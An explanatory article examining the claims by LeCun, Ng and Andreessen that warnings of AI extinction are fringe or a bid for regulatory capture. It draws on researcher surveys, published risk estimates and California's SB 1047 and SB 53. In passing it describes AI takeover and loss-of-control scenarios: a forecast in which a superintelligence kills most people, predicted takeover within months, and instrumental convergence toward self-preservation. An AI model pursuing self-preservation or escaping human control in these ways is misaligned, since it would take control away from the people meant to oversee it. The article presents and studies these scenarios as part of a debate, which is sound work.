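# The claim that warnings of AI extinction are fringe or a bid for regulatory capture

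## What did LeCun, Ng and Andreessen say about warnings of AI extinction?

The risk of extinction from AI is the chance that AI systems kill every human. Researchers had argued about it for years in a fairly small literature. The debate reached newspapers and legislatures in the spring of 2023 because several of the field's most eminent scientists and the heads of the companies building the most capable models said publicly that they took the risk seriously.

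Some technologists responded to warnings of AI extinction by saying the risk was imaginary. A few also criticized the people giving the warnings, saying that hardly any experts agreed with them, that they stood to profit, or that journalists indulged them. The best-known of these critics are the computer scientists Yann LeCun and Andrew Ng and the investor Marc Andreessen. All three are industry skeptics, meaning they build or fund AI and reject the warnings.

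### The warnings of spring 2023

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter asking AI labs for a six-month pause in training models more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest. The signatories included Elon Musk and the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI. They worried about jobs and, Fortune (2023) reported, about a path to superintelligence that could threaten civilization.

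On May 16 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a US Senate subcommittee that the government should license the most capable models. Two weeks later the Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, released a one-sentence statement whose signatories called for making the risk of extinction from AI a global priority on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. Bengio signed again, as did Geoffrey Hinton, who had just left Google. Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, the heads of the three main frontier AI companies, also signed. The organizers wanted to make it common knowledge that a growing number of experts shared the concern, so the number who shared it was open to dispute from the start.

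The skeptics had a large stake in the outcome. LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honor, with Hinton and Bengio, and in 2023 he was chief AI scientist at Meta and a professor at New York University. Meta had released its Llama models openly, so anyone could download the trained parameters and run them, and a licensing regime might have made such releases difficult or illegal. In an interview, TIME's *Yann LeCun*, he conceded that working at Meta colored his opinion to some extent. The Decoder's *Meta-AI chief Yann LeCun fears bleak AI future* defends him on the grounds that a scientist of his standing could choose his employer and that he may have started Meta's open strategy himself. Both can be true, so it is hard to attribute his views simply to his employment.

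Ng co-founded the Google Brain research team and the online teaching company Coursera, was chief scientist at the Chinese company Baidu, and founded DeepLearning.AI, which teaches people to build with AI. He also invests in AI startups, and small firms like these rely heavily on open models. Andreessen co-created Mosaic, the browser that became the foundation of Netscape, and later co-founded the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), according to Stratechery's *An Interview with Marc Andreessen about AI*. His firm invests in AI companies.

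### Andreessen's essay and the charge of a cult

Andreessen made the longest case in *Why AI Will Save the World*, an essay of nearly 7,000 words that a16z published on June 6, 2023, a week after the one-sentence statement. He told an interviewer he wrote it because a "hysterical freakout" had arrived in Washington (Shin, 2023, *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote ‘Why AI will save the world’*).

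Andreessen opens the essay by defining AI as mathematics and software code that teach computers to handle knowledge much as people do. He says people own and control it like any other technology. He then argues that since intelligence improves almost every outcome in a human life, a technology that adds to intelligence should improve those outcomes further. He calls spreading AI a moral obligation.

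Andreessen attributes the fear of AI to moral panic, a social contagion that convinces people a new technology will destroy the world or society. He writes that electric lighting, cars, radio and the internet each set off such a panic. He concedes that some technologies have led to bad outcomes and that a panic may inflate a legitimate concern, so the history cannot by itself settle whether the fear of AI has a basis. He then discusses "Baptists and bootleggers", an economist's name for coalitions of sincere reformers and people who profit from the reform, before addressing the fear of extinction on its merits.

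Andreessen's best-known argument is that AI, unlike animals, was not primed by evolution to fight for survival. He says AI is "math – code – computers" and is not alive, so it has no goals and can no more want to kill anyone than a toaster can. He calls the idea that it could a "category error".

Andreessen's argument is weakest where it moves from "not alive" to "has no goals". A chess program is not alive either, yet it reliably picks moves that beat its opponent. Most people who warn of extinction have in mind a capable system that pursues an objective its makers gave it, perhaps by accident, harming the humans who are in the way. Such a system needs no feelings, so Andreessen's answer to the idea of a machine that wakes up and turns murderous doesn't address it. He also calls the warnings unscientific, asking what observation would falsify them and how anyone would know that danger was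 near. Those are fair questions, but a critic could ask similar ones about his own assurance that AI will stay under control.

Andreessen then questions his opponents' motives, which he says he would normally avoid doing. He says their demands are extreme enough to justify it, citing bans on AI development and airstrikes on data centers. He suspects that AI builders who confess to guilt are boasting about the importance of their work. He says others are paid to be alarmed. He also writes that "AI risk" has become a cult in the San Francisco Bay Area.

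The cult Andreessen describes is millenarian, meaning that its members expect a total transformation of society that a devout few will bring about or survive. He quotes an encyclopedia definition of millenarianism and inserts AI terms in brackets, making the arrival of AI the transformation, and bans and airstrikes the dramatic events that alone can change the world. The definition fits to a degree, but it covers only the form of a belief and the habits of the people who hold it, and a correct prediction of disaster could have the same form. He writes that the cult has drawn in "fringe characters", along with "some actual industry experts" and a fair number of wealthy donors. Elsewhere in the essay he grants that some of the true believers are innovators of the technology.

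Andreessen accepts that AI carries risks. He agrees that criminals and hostile governments will use it, but thinks existing law and defensive uses of AI can deal with most of that. He thinks the greatest danger is that China wins global dominance in AI. His closing plan would let both large companies and startups build AI as aggressively as they can, but deny the large ones regulatory capture, the bending of regulation to serve the firms it should govern. The Decoder's *Will AI save the world?* quotes him as ruling out a cartel that government protects "due to incorrect claims of AI risk".

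These views place Andreessen close to the accelerationists, who want companies to develop AI as fast as possible and regard most restrictions as harmful. In June 2023 he urged the West to drive AI into its economy as fast and hard as it could. In "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto", published that October, he endorsed accelerationism by name, said that any slowing of AI would lead to deaths, and put "existential risk" on a list of enemy ideas. LeCun did not fully agree with him. In posts collected on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models and data, LeCun recommended a rebuttal of the manifesto's libertarian side and remarked that one can value technological progress while knowing that markets need regulation.

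In January 2026, Andreessen's firm, a16z, reissued *AI Will Save The World with Marc Andreessen and Martin Casado* (2023), a conversation from the same month as his essay. In it, Andreessen tells a partner at the firm that fears of existential catastrophe are misplaced.

### LeCun on how many researchers agree

The claim that few people believe in AI extinction scenarios is mainly LeCun's. He made it in April 2023, in a public conversation with Ng about the pause letter, transcribed in *Ng and LeCun on the 6-Month Pause (Transcript)*. He said the signatories had several motives, and that some feared someone would one day switch on an artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system with roughly human ability across most intellectual work) that would eliminate humanity at short notice. "I think few people really believe in this kind of scenario", he said, or see it as a definite threat that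 nobody can stop. He called the signatories with other worries, such as false or toxic output, much more reasonable.

The claim is narrow because it describes a sudden scenario and a definite, unstoppable threat. Someone who sees a one-in-ten chance of extinction over decades, with a decent prospect of preventing it, believes in neither. That person could still have signed the May statement, whose signatories asked for the risk to be made a priority and did not claim that extinction was certain. Surveys mostly collect probabilities, so they are evidence of how many researchers hold this milder view, not how many hold the stark one.

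LeCun's reasons are better than Andreessen's, because he grants that AI systems will have objectives. He told Ng there was "no question" that machines would equal or surpass human intelligence within a few decades, but he denied that they would want to rule. He argued that evolution gave humans and other social species a drive to dominate, and that engineers can leave it out of machines. They can also set objectives that a system must satisfy before it produces any output. In the TIME interview he compared writing such guardrails to writing laws, and making AI safe to the decades of engineering that made airliners safe. TIME's editors added a note that thousands of passengers died along the way. LeCun said that he could imagine how to make these systems safe and that Hinton and Bengio could not. But he also said that nobody yet had a good design for a superintelligent system, so his confidence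 rested on a method that nobody had tried at that level.

He could be as rude as Andreessen. In an early April post that DailyAI reproduces, he had called the idea of a "hard take-off", in which a superintelligent system dooms humanity the minute someone turns it on, "preposterously stupid". TIME reports that he likened fears of extinction to an "apocalyptic cult", a charge Andreessen also made.

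In October 2023 LeCun again appealed to numbers, writing that a "silent majority" of AI scientists and engineers needed to speak up. He said they do not believe in AI extinction scenarios, or believe that people have agency in making AI powerful, reliable and safe, and think open-source platforms are the best way to do so. The "or" makes this group broad, since a researcher who fears extinction and works to prevent it also believes in human agency. LeCun gave no count, and a silent majority is hard to count. Bengio replied that the issue was prudence, not belief in specific scenarios, and that nobody had given him a credible argument that powerful AI would be safe. In another post from those weeks, LeCun spoke for the "vast" majority of the profession, himself included.

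On October 29 Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT and a founder of the Future of Life Institute, told LeCun that "snark and corporate lobbying alone" could not refute the arguments of Hinton, Bengio, Russell and others. LeCun answered that Altman, Hassabis and Amodei were the ones lobbying, and that they were attempting regulatory capture of the AI industry. He said Tegmark, Hinton and Bengio were "giving ammunition" to the lobbyists. Tangermann quotes the post at some length in *Godfather of AI Warns That Powerful Companies Are Seizing Control of It*. In The Decoder's summary, LeCun treated Hinton, Bengio and Russell as exceptions in an academic community that mostly favors open research, though a professor can support open research and still think extinction possible.

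LeCun does not appear to have used the word "fringe" in these statements, though Andreessen did in 2023. It is a slightly unfair summary of LeCun's view because it suggests cranks, and the "exceptions" include colleagues as eminent as Hinton and Bengio, who are outnumbered.

### Ng and the word "lying"

Ng's attack came the next day, October 30, in an interview with the *Australian Financial Review*. Best of AI's *Google Brain founder says big tech is lying about AI extinction danger* (2023) reproduces the newspaper's headline, which includes the word "lying", but Ng's quoted words are milder. He said that some large technology companies would rather not compete with open source, "so they're creating fear of AI leading to human extinction", and that lobbyists had used that fear as a weapon to argue for laws that would damage the open-source community. Business Insider repeated "lying" in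 its own summary, though another version of its story has "inflating fears" in the headline.

The difference affects what evidence would support his claim. An executive is lying only if they disbelieve the warning, but they can create fear for gain while believing every word of it. Lobbying records can show what a company asked for and whom that would have hurt, but rarely what anyone believed.

Ng objected to licensing. He said that two bad ideas, that AI could make humanity extinct and that burdensome licensing was the remedy, together produced a "massively, colossally dumb" policy. He was in favor of "thoughtful regulation", according to SiliconANGLE's *Google Brain founder Andrew Ng says threat of AI causing human extinction* (2023). LeCun similarly accepted rules for products but opposed rules for research.

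Ng had explained in the April conversation why he dismissed extinction. He argued that AI could escape control only if someone built AGI, which he thought would probably take decades, and that AGI then outwitted billions of people who did not want it to harm them. He found this implausible "for decades or maybe centuries". He also noted that governments can order companies to shut down their servers, whereas nobody can switch off an escaped virus. He considered talk of doom another kind of hype, like the inflated hopes for self-driving cars that he admitted he had shared.

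Hinton replied within a day that he had left Google so that he could speak freely about the threat, and that this did not fit the idea of a big-tech conspiracy. His resignation is a strong answer to the claim that all the warnings come from people protecting a market, but it doesn't refute Ng's quoted accusation, which was against certain companies. Hassabis, whom LeCun had accused by name, denied to CNBC that DeepMind was seeking regulatory capture. Yet LeCun partly agreed with him, writing in a post from the same period that Hassabis, at least, was sincere.

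### Three claims that need separate tests

LeCun, Ng and Andreessen made claims about how many people warn of AI extinction, their motives for doing so, and the coverage the warnings receive. They often made these claims together, but evidence for one is seldom evidence for another.

| | Numbers: few experts believe the warnings | Motives: those who warn gain by it | Coverage: the press amplifies the warnings unduly |
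|---|---|---|---|
| LeCun | His main claim in 2023 | Yes, of company heads; he saw academics as their unwitting helpers | In passing |
| Ng | No; he called the scenario implausible without counting believers | Yes, of large technology companies that compete with open models | Mildly; he thought the media had swung too far against technology in general |
| Andreessen | Only by implication, through the picture of a cult | Yes, and most widely, taking in researchers and activists as well as companies | Yes; he complained of "stratospheric" coverage |

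Surveys of researchers can test the claim about how many people share the warnings. The claim about motives depends on who asked for which rules and who would have paid for them. LeCun has since widened his charge about motives. He told Axios in 2026 that chief executives have "a vested interest" in making their products seem powerful, as Capacity's *‘Don’t listen to CEOs’* (2026) reports. Testing the claim about coverage requires some idea of how much attention the warnings deserve, which depends partly on how many informed people share them.

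The claims are also in tension with one another. If the heads of the three leading AI companies are behind the alarm, "fringe" poorly describes a concern raised at the center of the industry. A skeptic could reply that the executives don't mean what they say, as the word "lying" in the headline suggests, but Ng doesn't go that far in the words quoted, and LeCun exempted Hassabis from the charge.

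## Is fear of extinction from AI a fringe view among researchers?

When LeCun said that few people really believe in extinction scenarios, he could have meant that few researchers think extinction is likely, or that few give it even a serious chance, such as one in ten. The second claim would be more damaging to the people who warn of extinction. Surveys can test both. "Fringe" also suggests that the field does not respect the worried researchers, and testing that requires looking at who they are.

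Suppose that ten researchers put the chance of extinction from AI at 0, 1, 2, 5, 10, 10, 10, 15, 20 and 50%. The median, the midpoint of the ranked answers, is 10%, and only one researcher thinks extinction as likely as not. Skeptics and people who fear extinction could both cite these answers truthfully, since nine of the ten expect humanity to survive but six see at least a 10% chance that it won't.

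Small changes in the answers can change these figures a lot. If the three people who said 10% had said 9%, the share giving at least 10% would fall from six in ten to three in ten. If the one who said 50% had said 90%, the average would rise from 12.3% to 16.3%, but the median would not change.

### The AI Impacts surveys

The best-known figures come from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley. Its lead researcher, Katja Grace, ran large surveys of AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, as she recounts in the group's methods *FAQ*. In September 2026 the group published the 2024 results, which cover 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at major AI conferences. According to Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, over half gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and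 72% wanted safety research to have higher priority. Scott Alexander is a psychiatrist and blogger who argues that the danger is serious.

If over half gave at least 10%, the median was at least 10% too. Most of this sample therefore saw a serious chance of extinction or something comparably bad, so LeCun's claim is wrong if he meant that few researchers do. It may be right if he meant that few think extinction is likely, since a person who answers 10% thinks there is a 90% chance that the disaster won't happen.

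Concern may have grown since the previous survey, but the results are hard to compare. In October 2023, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, using several versions of the extinction question. Depending on the wording, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reproduces one version, which 1,321 people answered. Their median answer was 5% and their mean was 16.2%. A mean so far above the median implies that a minority gave very high answers.

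Alexander quotes the outcome in the same words as that version, so the median for it seems to have at least doubled by 2024. But about half of the respondents in 2023 already gave at least a 10% chance when the question was worded differently, and some of the apparent rise could come from comparing different questions. The 2023 respondents were also mostly hopeful. 68% thought good outcomes from advanced AI were more likely than bad ones, which is consistent with seeing a 10% chance of catastrophe.

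### A survey that points the other way

A survey by a University College London (UCL) team seems to show the opposite. For *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) asked researchers who had published AI papers an open question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Of 3,718 answers, only 3.4% concerned existential risk. Malicious use was the most common answer, at 10.6%, followed by misuse, misinformation and job losses. The team ran the survey in June and July 2024, the same year as the newest AI Impacts survey, so a change in opinion over time is unlikely to explain the difference.

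Much of the difference in results comes from the difference in questions. A researcher who worries most about misinformation may still see a 10% chance of extinction. No topic in the UCL survey reached 11%, so by this measure every fear about AI belongs to a small minority. Karanam goes too far in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* by answering that the survey suggests they are not. The survey team counted worries about alignment and control (making AI systems do what people want) separately, at 4.0%, and disempowerment at 1.0%. But even if no answer fell under more than one heading, these two and existential risk would total only about 8%.

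The UCL result still helps LeCun's case. Someone who sincerely saw a 10% chance of everybody dying would probably name it as their greatest worry, and few respondents did. The two samples may have differed a good deal, but it seems at least as likely that many researchers who answer 10% when asked for a number don't firmly believe it. In the UCL survey, 87% thought AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks, and only 9% thought the risks were greater.

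Expectations about AGI account for part of the disagreement, since people who doubt it will be built have little reason to fear it. Among UCL respondents, 5% of those who thought AGI inevitable named existential risk or alignment as their main worry, compared with 1% of those who did not. O'Donovan and colleagues also cite a survey of 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a leading professional society, in which 76% thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce AGI.

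Some AI experts think catastrophic risks from AI warrant concern and also that people overstate them. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe), Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts. Of these, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that people generally overstate those risks. Because the shares add up to 120%, at least about a fifth of the sample must have agreed with both statements.

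Field also found that the least worried respondents knew least about the arguments. For example, 63% had at most heard the name of "instrumental convergence", the prediction that advanced AI systems with very different goals would share sub-goals such as self-preservation. The arguments may persuade people who study them. But people who are already worried are more likely to study them, and a single survey cannot distinguish between these explanations.

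Alexander claims that experts outside the companies are just as concerned as those inside. He notes that most of the 1,580 respondents were academics, but he gives no separate figures for them, so the survey result as he reports it cannot establish this. Karanam offers some support, finding that the share naming existential risk was about the same in universities and industry. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. On the related question of whether AI would improve itself explosively, the academics were more skeptical than the company researchers, but 20 of the 25 ranked the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks.

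### How far to trust the percentages

Most people invited to take these surveys don't respond. The UCL team emailed 99,516 authors and reports a response rate of 7.6%, which counts everyone who started the survey. About 5.3% finished, and the team analyzed 4,260 responses, 4.3% of those invited. Field's response rate was 10%. He recruited most of his safety researchers through a safety fellowship, which probably raised the level of concern in his results a little.

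People who fear extinction from AI may be more willing to answer surveys about it than people who find the subject silly. The audience at the Harvard event described in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* is an extreme case. Its median estimate before the event was around 50%, ten times the median among researchers in 2023, though the question was slightly different. AI Impacts compared respondents with non-respondents in 2023 to look for bias. Such checks are useful, but they can only use facts available for both groups, and non-respondents' views on extinction are unknown.

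The question also combines extinction with "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment," so the answers don't give the risk of extinction alone. A researcher might answer 10% and mean a 2% chance that everyone dies and an 8% chance that people survive but permanently lose control of their future. The combined figure is therefore an upper limit on that person's estimate of extinction. Journalists often omit this detail. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* describes headlines from January 2024 reporting that researchers saw a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity. Those headlines left out disempowerment and presented the median of widely scattered answers as researchers' collective belief.

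O'Donovan and colleagues object to asking for such probabilities at all. They say it treats researchers as having privileged access to the future and hides how uncertain and varied their views are. They have a point, because people who are good at building AI need not be good at predicting its effects on the world, and there are no past AI extinctions to estimate the odds from. This is a reason not to read a 10% median as a measurement of the danger. It is a much weaker defense of LeCun, whose claim was about what researchers believe, since a survey can record a belief whether or not it is well founded. The skeptics are also forecasting when they say the chance is negligible.

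More recent surveys suggest wide unease, though they measured things other than the probability of extinction. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports the judgments of 272 experts in late 2025. Under business as usual, they gave 18 of 24 risks more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030. But a catastrophe there could mean a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, both far short of extinction. In November 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favored slowing or stopping frontier development. Someone could favor that because of jobs or cyberattacks, so the result can't be used as an estimate of the probability of extinction.

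### What the leading figures say

Respected researchers take the risk seriously. Of the three who shared the Turing Award, Hinton and Bengio signed the Center for AI Safety statement, and only LeCun dismisses the danger. According to a video script by jai on the Effective Altruism Forum, LeCun called it a "simple fact" that the people terrified of AGI "are rarely the people who actually build AI models".

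Fear of extinction from AI is now hard to dismiss as a fringe view among researchers. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which warns of "a real risk" that AI development will accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control the results. The signatories include Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. Although the statement does not mention extinction, and the signatories' employers might conceivably gain from such warnings, the signatories are people who build AI models.

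Several well-known researchers have given their own estimates of the risk. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* lists some of them, and The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk* includes another from Google DeepMind.

| Person | Estimate | What the number refers to | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yann LeCun | Effectively zero | An existential catastrophe caused by AI | Field |
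| Neel Nanda, Google DeepMind | At least 10% | Human extinction | The Jerusalem Post |
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | Over 10% | Human extinction within a decade | Axios |
| Geoffrey Hinton | 10–20%, or 10–50% | Human extinction | Axios; Alexander for the wider range |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | 25% | Things going "really, really badly" | Axios |
| Daniel Kokotajlo, formerly of OpenAI | About 80% | AI killing everyone | Alexander |
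| Roman Yampolskiy, computer scientist | 99% | An existential catastrophe caused by AI | Field |

The estimates do not all describe the same event or period, so averaging them would make no sense. Axios points out that inside a lab, 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology. Estimates from people who know the field range from zero to 99%, which suggests they reflect uncertainty more than measurement.

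Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, has become more alarmed as systems have improved. He left OpenAI in 2021 to found a nonprofit that works on alignment, and joined OpenAI's board in September 2026. That month he saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*). In November he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that AI systems could take over within six to twelve months, and he called for a pause until alignment and security were much better (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Quickly, There's No Time*). Takeover need not mean extinction, and Christiano's wording in September, quoted by Axios, was that "most people could die" if people permanently lose control of a superintelligence.

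Serious people still disagree with all this. The psychologist Steven Pinker, who expressed skepticism about such scenarios in a 2018 book, returned to the subject on November 23 in a long essay, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (Pinker, 2026). The essay begins, under the heading "Really? Really?", with "AI 2027", a forecast that Alexander co-wrote. In one of the forecast's endings, a superintelligent AI finds humans an impediment and kills nearly everyone with biological weapons in 2030.

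Pinker's main objection is that people who predict doom treat intelligence as a single quantity of power, which they extend from animals through humans to an all-knowing machine (quoted in Alexander, 2026, *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*). He thinks any intelligent system is a mechanism that solves some problems well and others badly, and that it can learn about the world only by observation and experiment.

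Alexander replies that each generation of OpenAI's GPT models has been more capable than the last across many skills, from translation to forecasting, and that nobody has given a good reason for progress to stop just short of human level. He adds that Pinker doubted in 2022 that larger models would overcome simple failures of arithmetic, which they soon did. Alexander has the stronger argument here, since a system could be dangerous without being all-knowing. But even if AI becomes more capable, it doesn't follow that it will turn on people, so a skeptic can accept his whole reply and still think extinction very unlikely.

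A count of opinions can't settle which view is right, because most researchers could be wrong in either direction. Opinions also change. A poll taken before ChatGPT would have counted Bengio as unworried. In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, he writes that for years he accepted the field's usual reasons for setting the danger aside, chiefly that human-level AI was decades or centuries away. After ChatGPT and GPT-4, he revised that estimate to between 5 and 20 years, with 90% confidence.

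In the essay, Bengio also expands on his short reply to LeCun about prudence. He does not name LeCun, and he criticizes both people who are certain of doom and people who ridicule the idea as science fiction. He recalls the physicists Enrico Fermi and Leo Szilard, who in 1939 were considering whether a nuclear chain reaction was possible. Fermi put the chance at about 10% and thought the conservative course was to play down the possibility, while Szilard thought it was to assume the reaction would happen and take precautions.

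## Do AI companies warn of extinction to win rules that shut out rivals?

Most of the researchers in the surveys would gain little from a law requiring licenses for AI models, but Altman, Hassabis and Amodei, who run the three main frontier AI companies, might gain a lot. LeCun, Ng and Andreessen all argued that some of the alarm serves to frighten governments into passing rules that keep out competitors.

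### How a warning could shut out rivals

Suppose an AI company warns that systems like its own might kill everyone. Voters and legislators get scared and want rules. Few legislators know how to test an AI model, so they consult the companies that build the best ones, and those companies recommend procedures that they already follow or can easily afford. Compliance burdens small companies most because much of its cost is fixed. A team of lawyers and safety testers costs about as much for a company with a thousand customers as for one with a hundred million. The rules may also bar open models, for example by requiring developers to keep the ability to shut a model down, which they can't do once other people have downloaded copies.

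Suppose a license costs every developer $20 million a year. A company with $20 billion in revenue would spend 0.1% of its revenue on the license, which may be worth it if the rule drives away a few competitors. A start-up with $20 million in revenue would have to spend all of its revenue, so it would close or sell itself to the large company.

An exemption for small developers reverses this. If the law covers only companies with revenue above $500 million, the large company still pays $20 million and the start-up pays nothing. But a competitor with $600 million in revenue would pay 3.3% of it, about 33 times the large company's share. A start-up that builds its product on another company's open model would also suffer if the law led that company to stop releasing the model. Whether a rule protects the biggest companies depends mostly on details like these.

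The economist Bruce Yandle described the politics of such rules in 1983, using laws that closed liquor stores on Sundays as an example. Baptists supported the laws on moral grounds, which gave politicians a respectable reason to vote for them. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, liked the laws because they removed legal competition one day a week. The two groups didn't need to meet. The Baptists in this model are sincere, and they may be right about the harm alcohol does.

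In his essay for a16z, Andreessen moves the story to national Prohibition in the 1920s and adds that the bootleggers win. His example is the Dodd-Frank Act, which Congress passed in 2010 after the financial crisis. He says reformers wanted to break up the "too big to fail" banks, but the big banks co-opted the law and are now much larger. The banks did grow, but this is weak evidence that they got the law they wanted, because American banking had been concentrating for decades before 2010 and large banks fought many parts of the Act.

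### What the companies have asked for

The companies have asked for regulation. Altman proposed licensing in 2023, and by July 2026 he, Amodei and Hassabis had all published plans, which Axios' *Behind the Curtain* compares. Amodei wanted a federal agency like the one that regulates aviation, with the power from the start to block a model's release. Hassabis preferred a standards body that the industry would fund and the government would oversee. Its reviews would be voluntary at first and could later become mandatory. Altman proposed a US-led international forum, modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, to certify countries and companies.

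Axios points out that the three companies already have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts that certification would demand, and that start-ups and open-source developers would find it much harder to get certified. The capture theory would predict this. But three rivals might also agree on outside testing if each had noticed a real danger, so their agreement doesn't show which explanation is right.

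The companies disagreed about open models, which LeCun and Ng say the warnings are meant to suppress. In July 2026 Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Google and OpenAI signed a letter urging Washington not to restrict open models. Anthropic was the most prominent holdout, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), though Amodei wrote that the company had never advocated a ban. Google and OpenAI sell closed models and would gain from a ban, so their signatures are evidence against the theory that AI companies warn of extinction to shut out rivals, but weak evidence, because signing a letter commits them to little.

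Amodei's own proposal deserves more suspicion. Quartz (2026) reports that he wanted mandatory safety testing for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, with an exemption for less capable models from start-ups and universities. Because that exemption depends on capability rather than revenue, as in the invented example, a small company that reached the frontier cheaply would have to pay for the tests. This could well happen, since the Chinese open model Kimi K3 had just come close to the best American models at a fraction of the cost. Open models might also fail the tests more often, because anyone who downloads one can remove its safeguards. The rule could therefore keep powerful open models off the market without banning them by name, though their removable safeguards are also a reason to worry about them.

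### Warnings that came before the companies

Amodei and Altman both warned about AI before they had AI companies to protect. In a debate in October 2013, when he did not work in technology, Amodei discussed the risk that superintelligence would destroy humanity. Alexander links to a 62-page record of the debate. In 2017, as an employee of OpenAI, Amodei told a podcast that he hoped AI organizations could cooperate on safety. Altman wrote in February 2015, before OpenAI existed, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival.

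These records make it unlikely that either man invented the fear to protect a market. Commercial interest may still influence what they say now, since someone can sincerely hold a belief for years and then find it profitable. But Altman's warnings softened for a while when OpenAI was far richer. In late 2023, he said he didn't think humanity would go extinct.

Other people gave up money or position to issue warnings, as Hinton did when he left Google. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticize it, even though, according to Alexander, refusing could have cost him $2 million in equity. Hassabis stayed at DeepMind, and his denial that it wanted regulatory capture is weaker evidence, because a company that did want it would also deny it.

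### Two California bills

Bills are a better test of this claim than speeches, because a company has to support or oppose a particular text. If companies warn of extinction to get rules that hurt smaller rivals, we would expect them to support bills based on those warnings, and we would expect the bills to burden small developers most. California's legislature passed two bills based on such warnings.

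| | SB 1047 (2024) | SB 53 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Who was covered | Developers of models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and over $100 million to train | Developers of models above the same computing threshold, with the heaviest duties only for those with revenue above $500 million |
| Main duties | Safety plans, outside audits, the ability to shut a model down, and liability for severe harm | Published safety plans, reports of serious incidents, and protection for whistleblowers |
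| OpenAI | Opposed | Lobbied against it |
| Meta | Opposed | Lobbied against it |
| Google | Opposed | No prominent public position |
| Anthropic | Asked for changes, then said the benefits probably outweighed the costs | Endorsed |
| Outcome | Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it | Newsom signed it |

SB 1047 is evidence against the capture theory. The bill left small developers alone, and both OpenAI and Google opposed it a little over a year after their AI chiefs had signed the statement on extinction. Newsom complained in his veto message that it applied only to the largest and most expensive models. Skeptics had a better argument about open models. Meta could not guarantee that it would be able to shut down copies of Llama on other people's computers, and it might have stopped releasing its largest models if it faced liability for what others did with them. The final text partly addressed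 this objection by limiting the shutdown duty to copies under the developer's control.

SB 53 fits the claim of regulatory capture more closely, because Anthropic, the company best known for its warnings, endorsed it. But the law put its heaviest duties on Anthropic and its largest competitors. In an August 2026 post that The Code reproduces, Amodei said that Anthropic had been "ambivalent" about SB 1047 and that both bills exempted companies below a threshold of revenue or training. He said the company tried to write proposals that would slow the frontier companies and help smaller ones.

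OpenAI argued in both years that Washington should set the rules. This could be seen as a plan to get a single regulator that large companies can influence more easily than fifty states. Transformer's *A deal not worth making* reports that the industry has also pushed for Congress to override state AI laws. If Congress did that and put little in their place, the companies would get weak rules, a different kind of regulatory capture from the one LeCun and Ng describe.

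### What policy experts feared

Policy experts interviewed for *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, a 2024 study by Wei, Ezell and colleagues, worried more about weak rules than about strict ones. Most feared that industry influence would produce weak regulation or none. The 17 interviews, held that January and February, were with congressional staff, academics and people at think tanks and advocacy groups, none of whom then worked for a developer of general-purpose AI.

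| Channel | How it works | Interviews that raised it, of 17 |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steering which problems and remedies policymakers consider | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobbying, private meetings and events | 13 |
| Academic capture | Funding researchers and supplying them with computing power | 10 |
| Information management | Withholding facts or releasing only favorable ones | 9 |
| Status | Drawing on technical prestige or fame | 7 |
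| Media capture | Reaching policymakers through the press | 7 |

A warning of extinction could be agenda-setting, since it can take up time that would otherwise go to other harms. But many of the examples in the interviews were arguments against regulation, such as the claims that rules would make America lose its race with China and that open-source AI drives economic growth. Andreessen made the first argument himself.

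Only three interviews discussed companies using AI policy to affect competition, and two of those experts doubted that it mattered. One said that regulatory barriers were irrelevant when training a model could cost a billion dollars. The other said that companies weren't trying to build barriers around their products because they had yet to commercialize them successfully. That second reason no longer holds, since Anthropic's revenue was running at $65 billion a year by August 2026, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Kahn (2026) in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*. The study is small and predates both California votes, so it is better evidence of how influence works than of what the companies want now.

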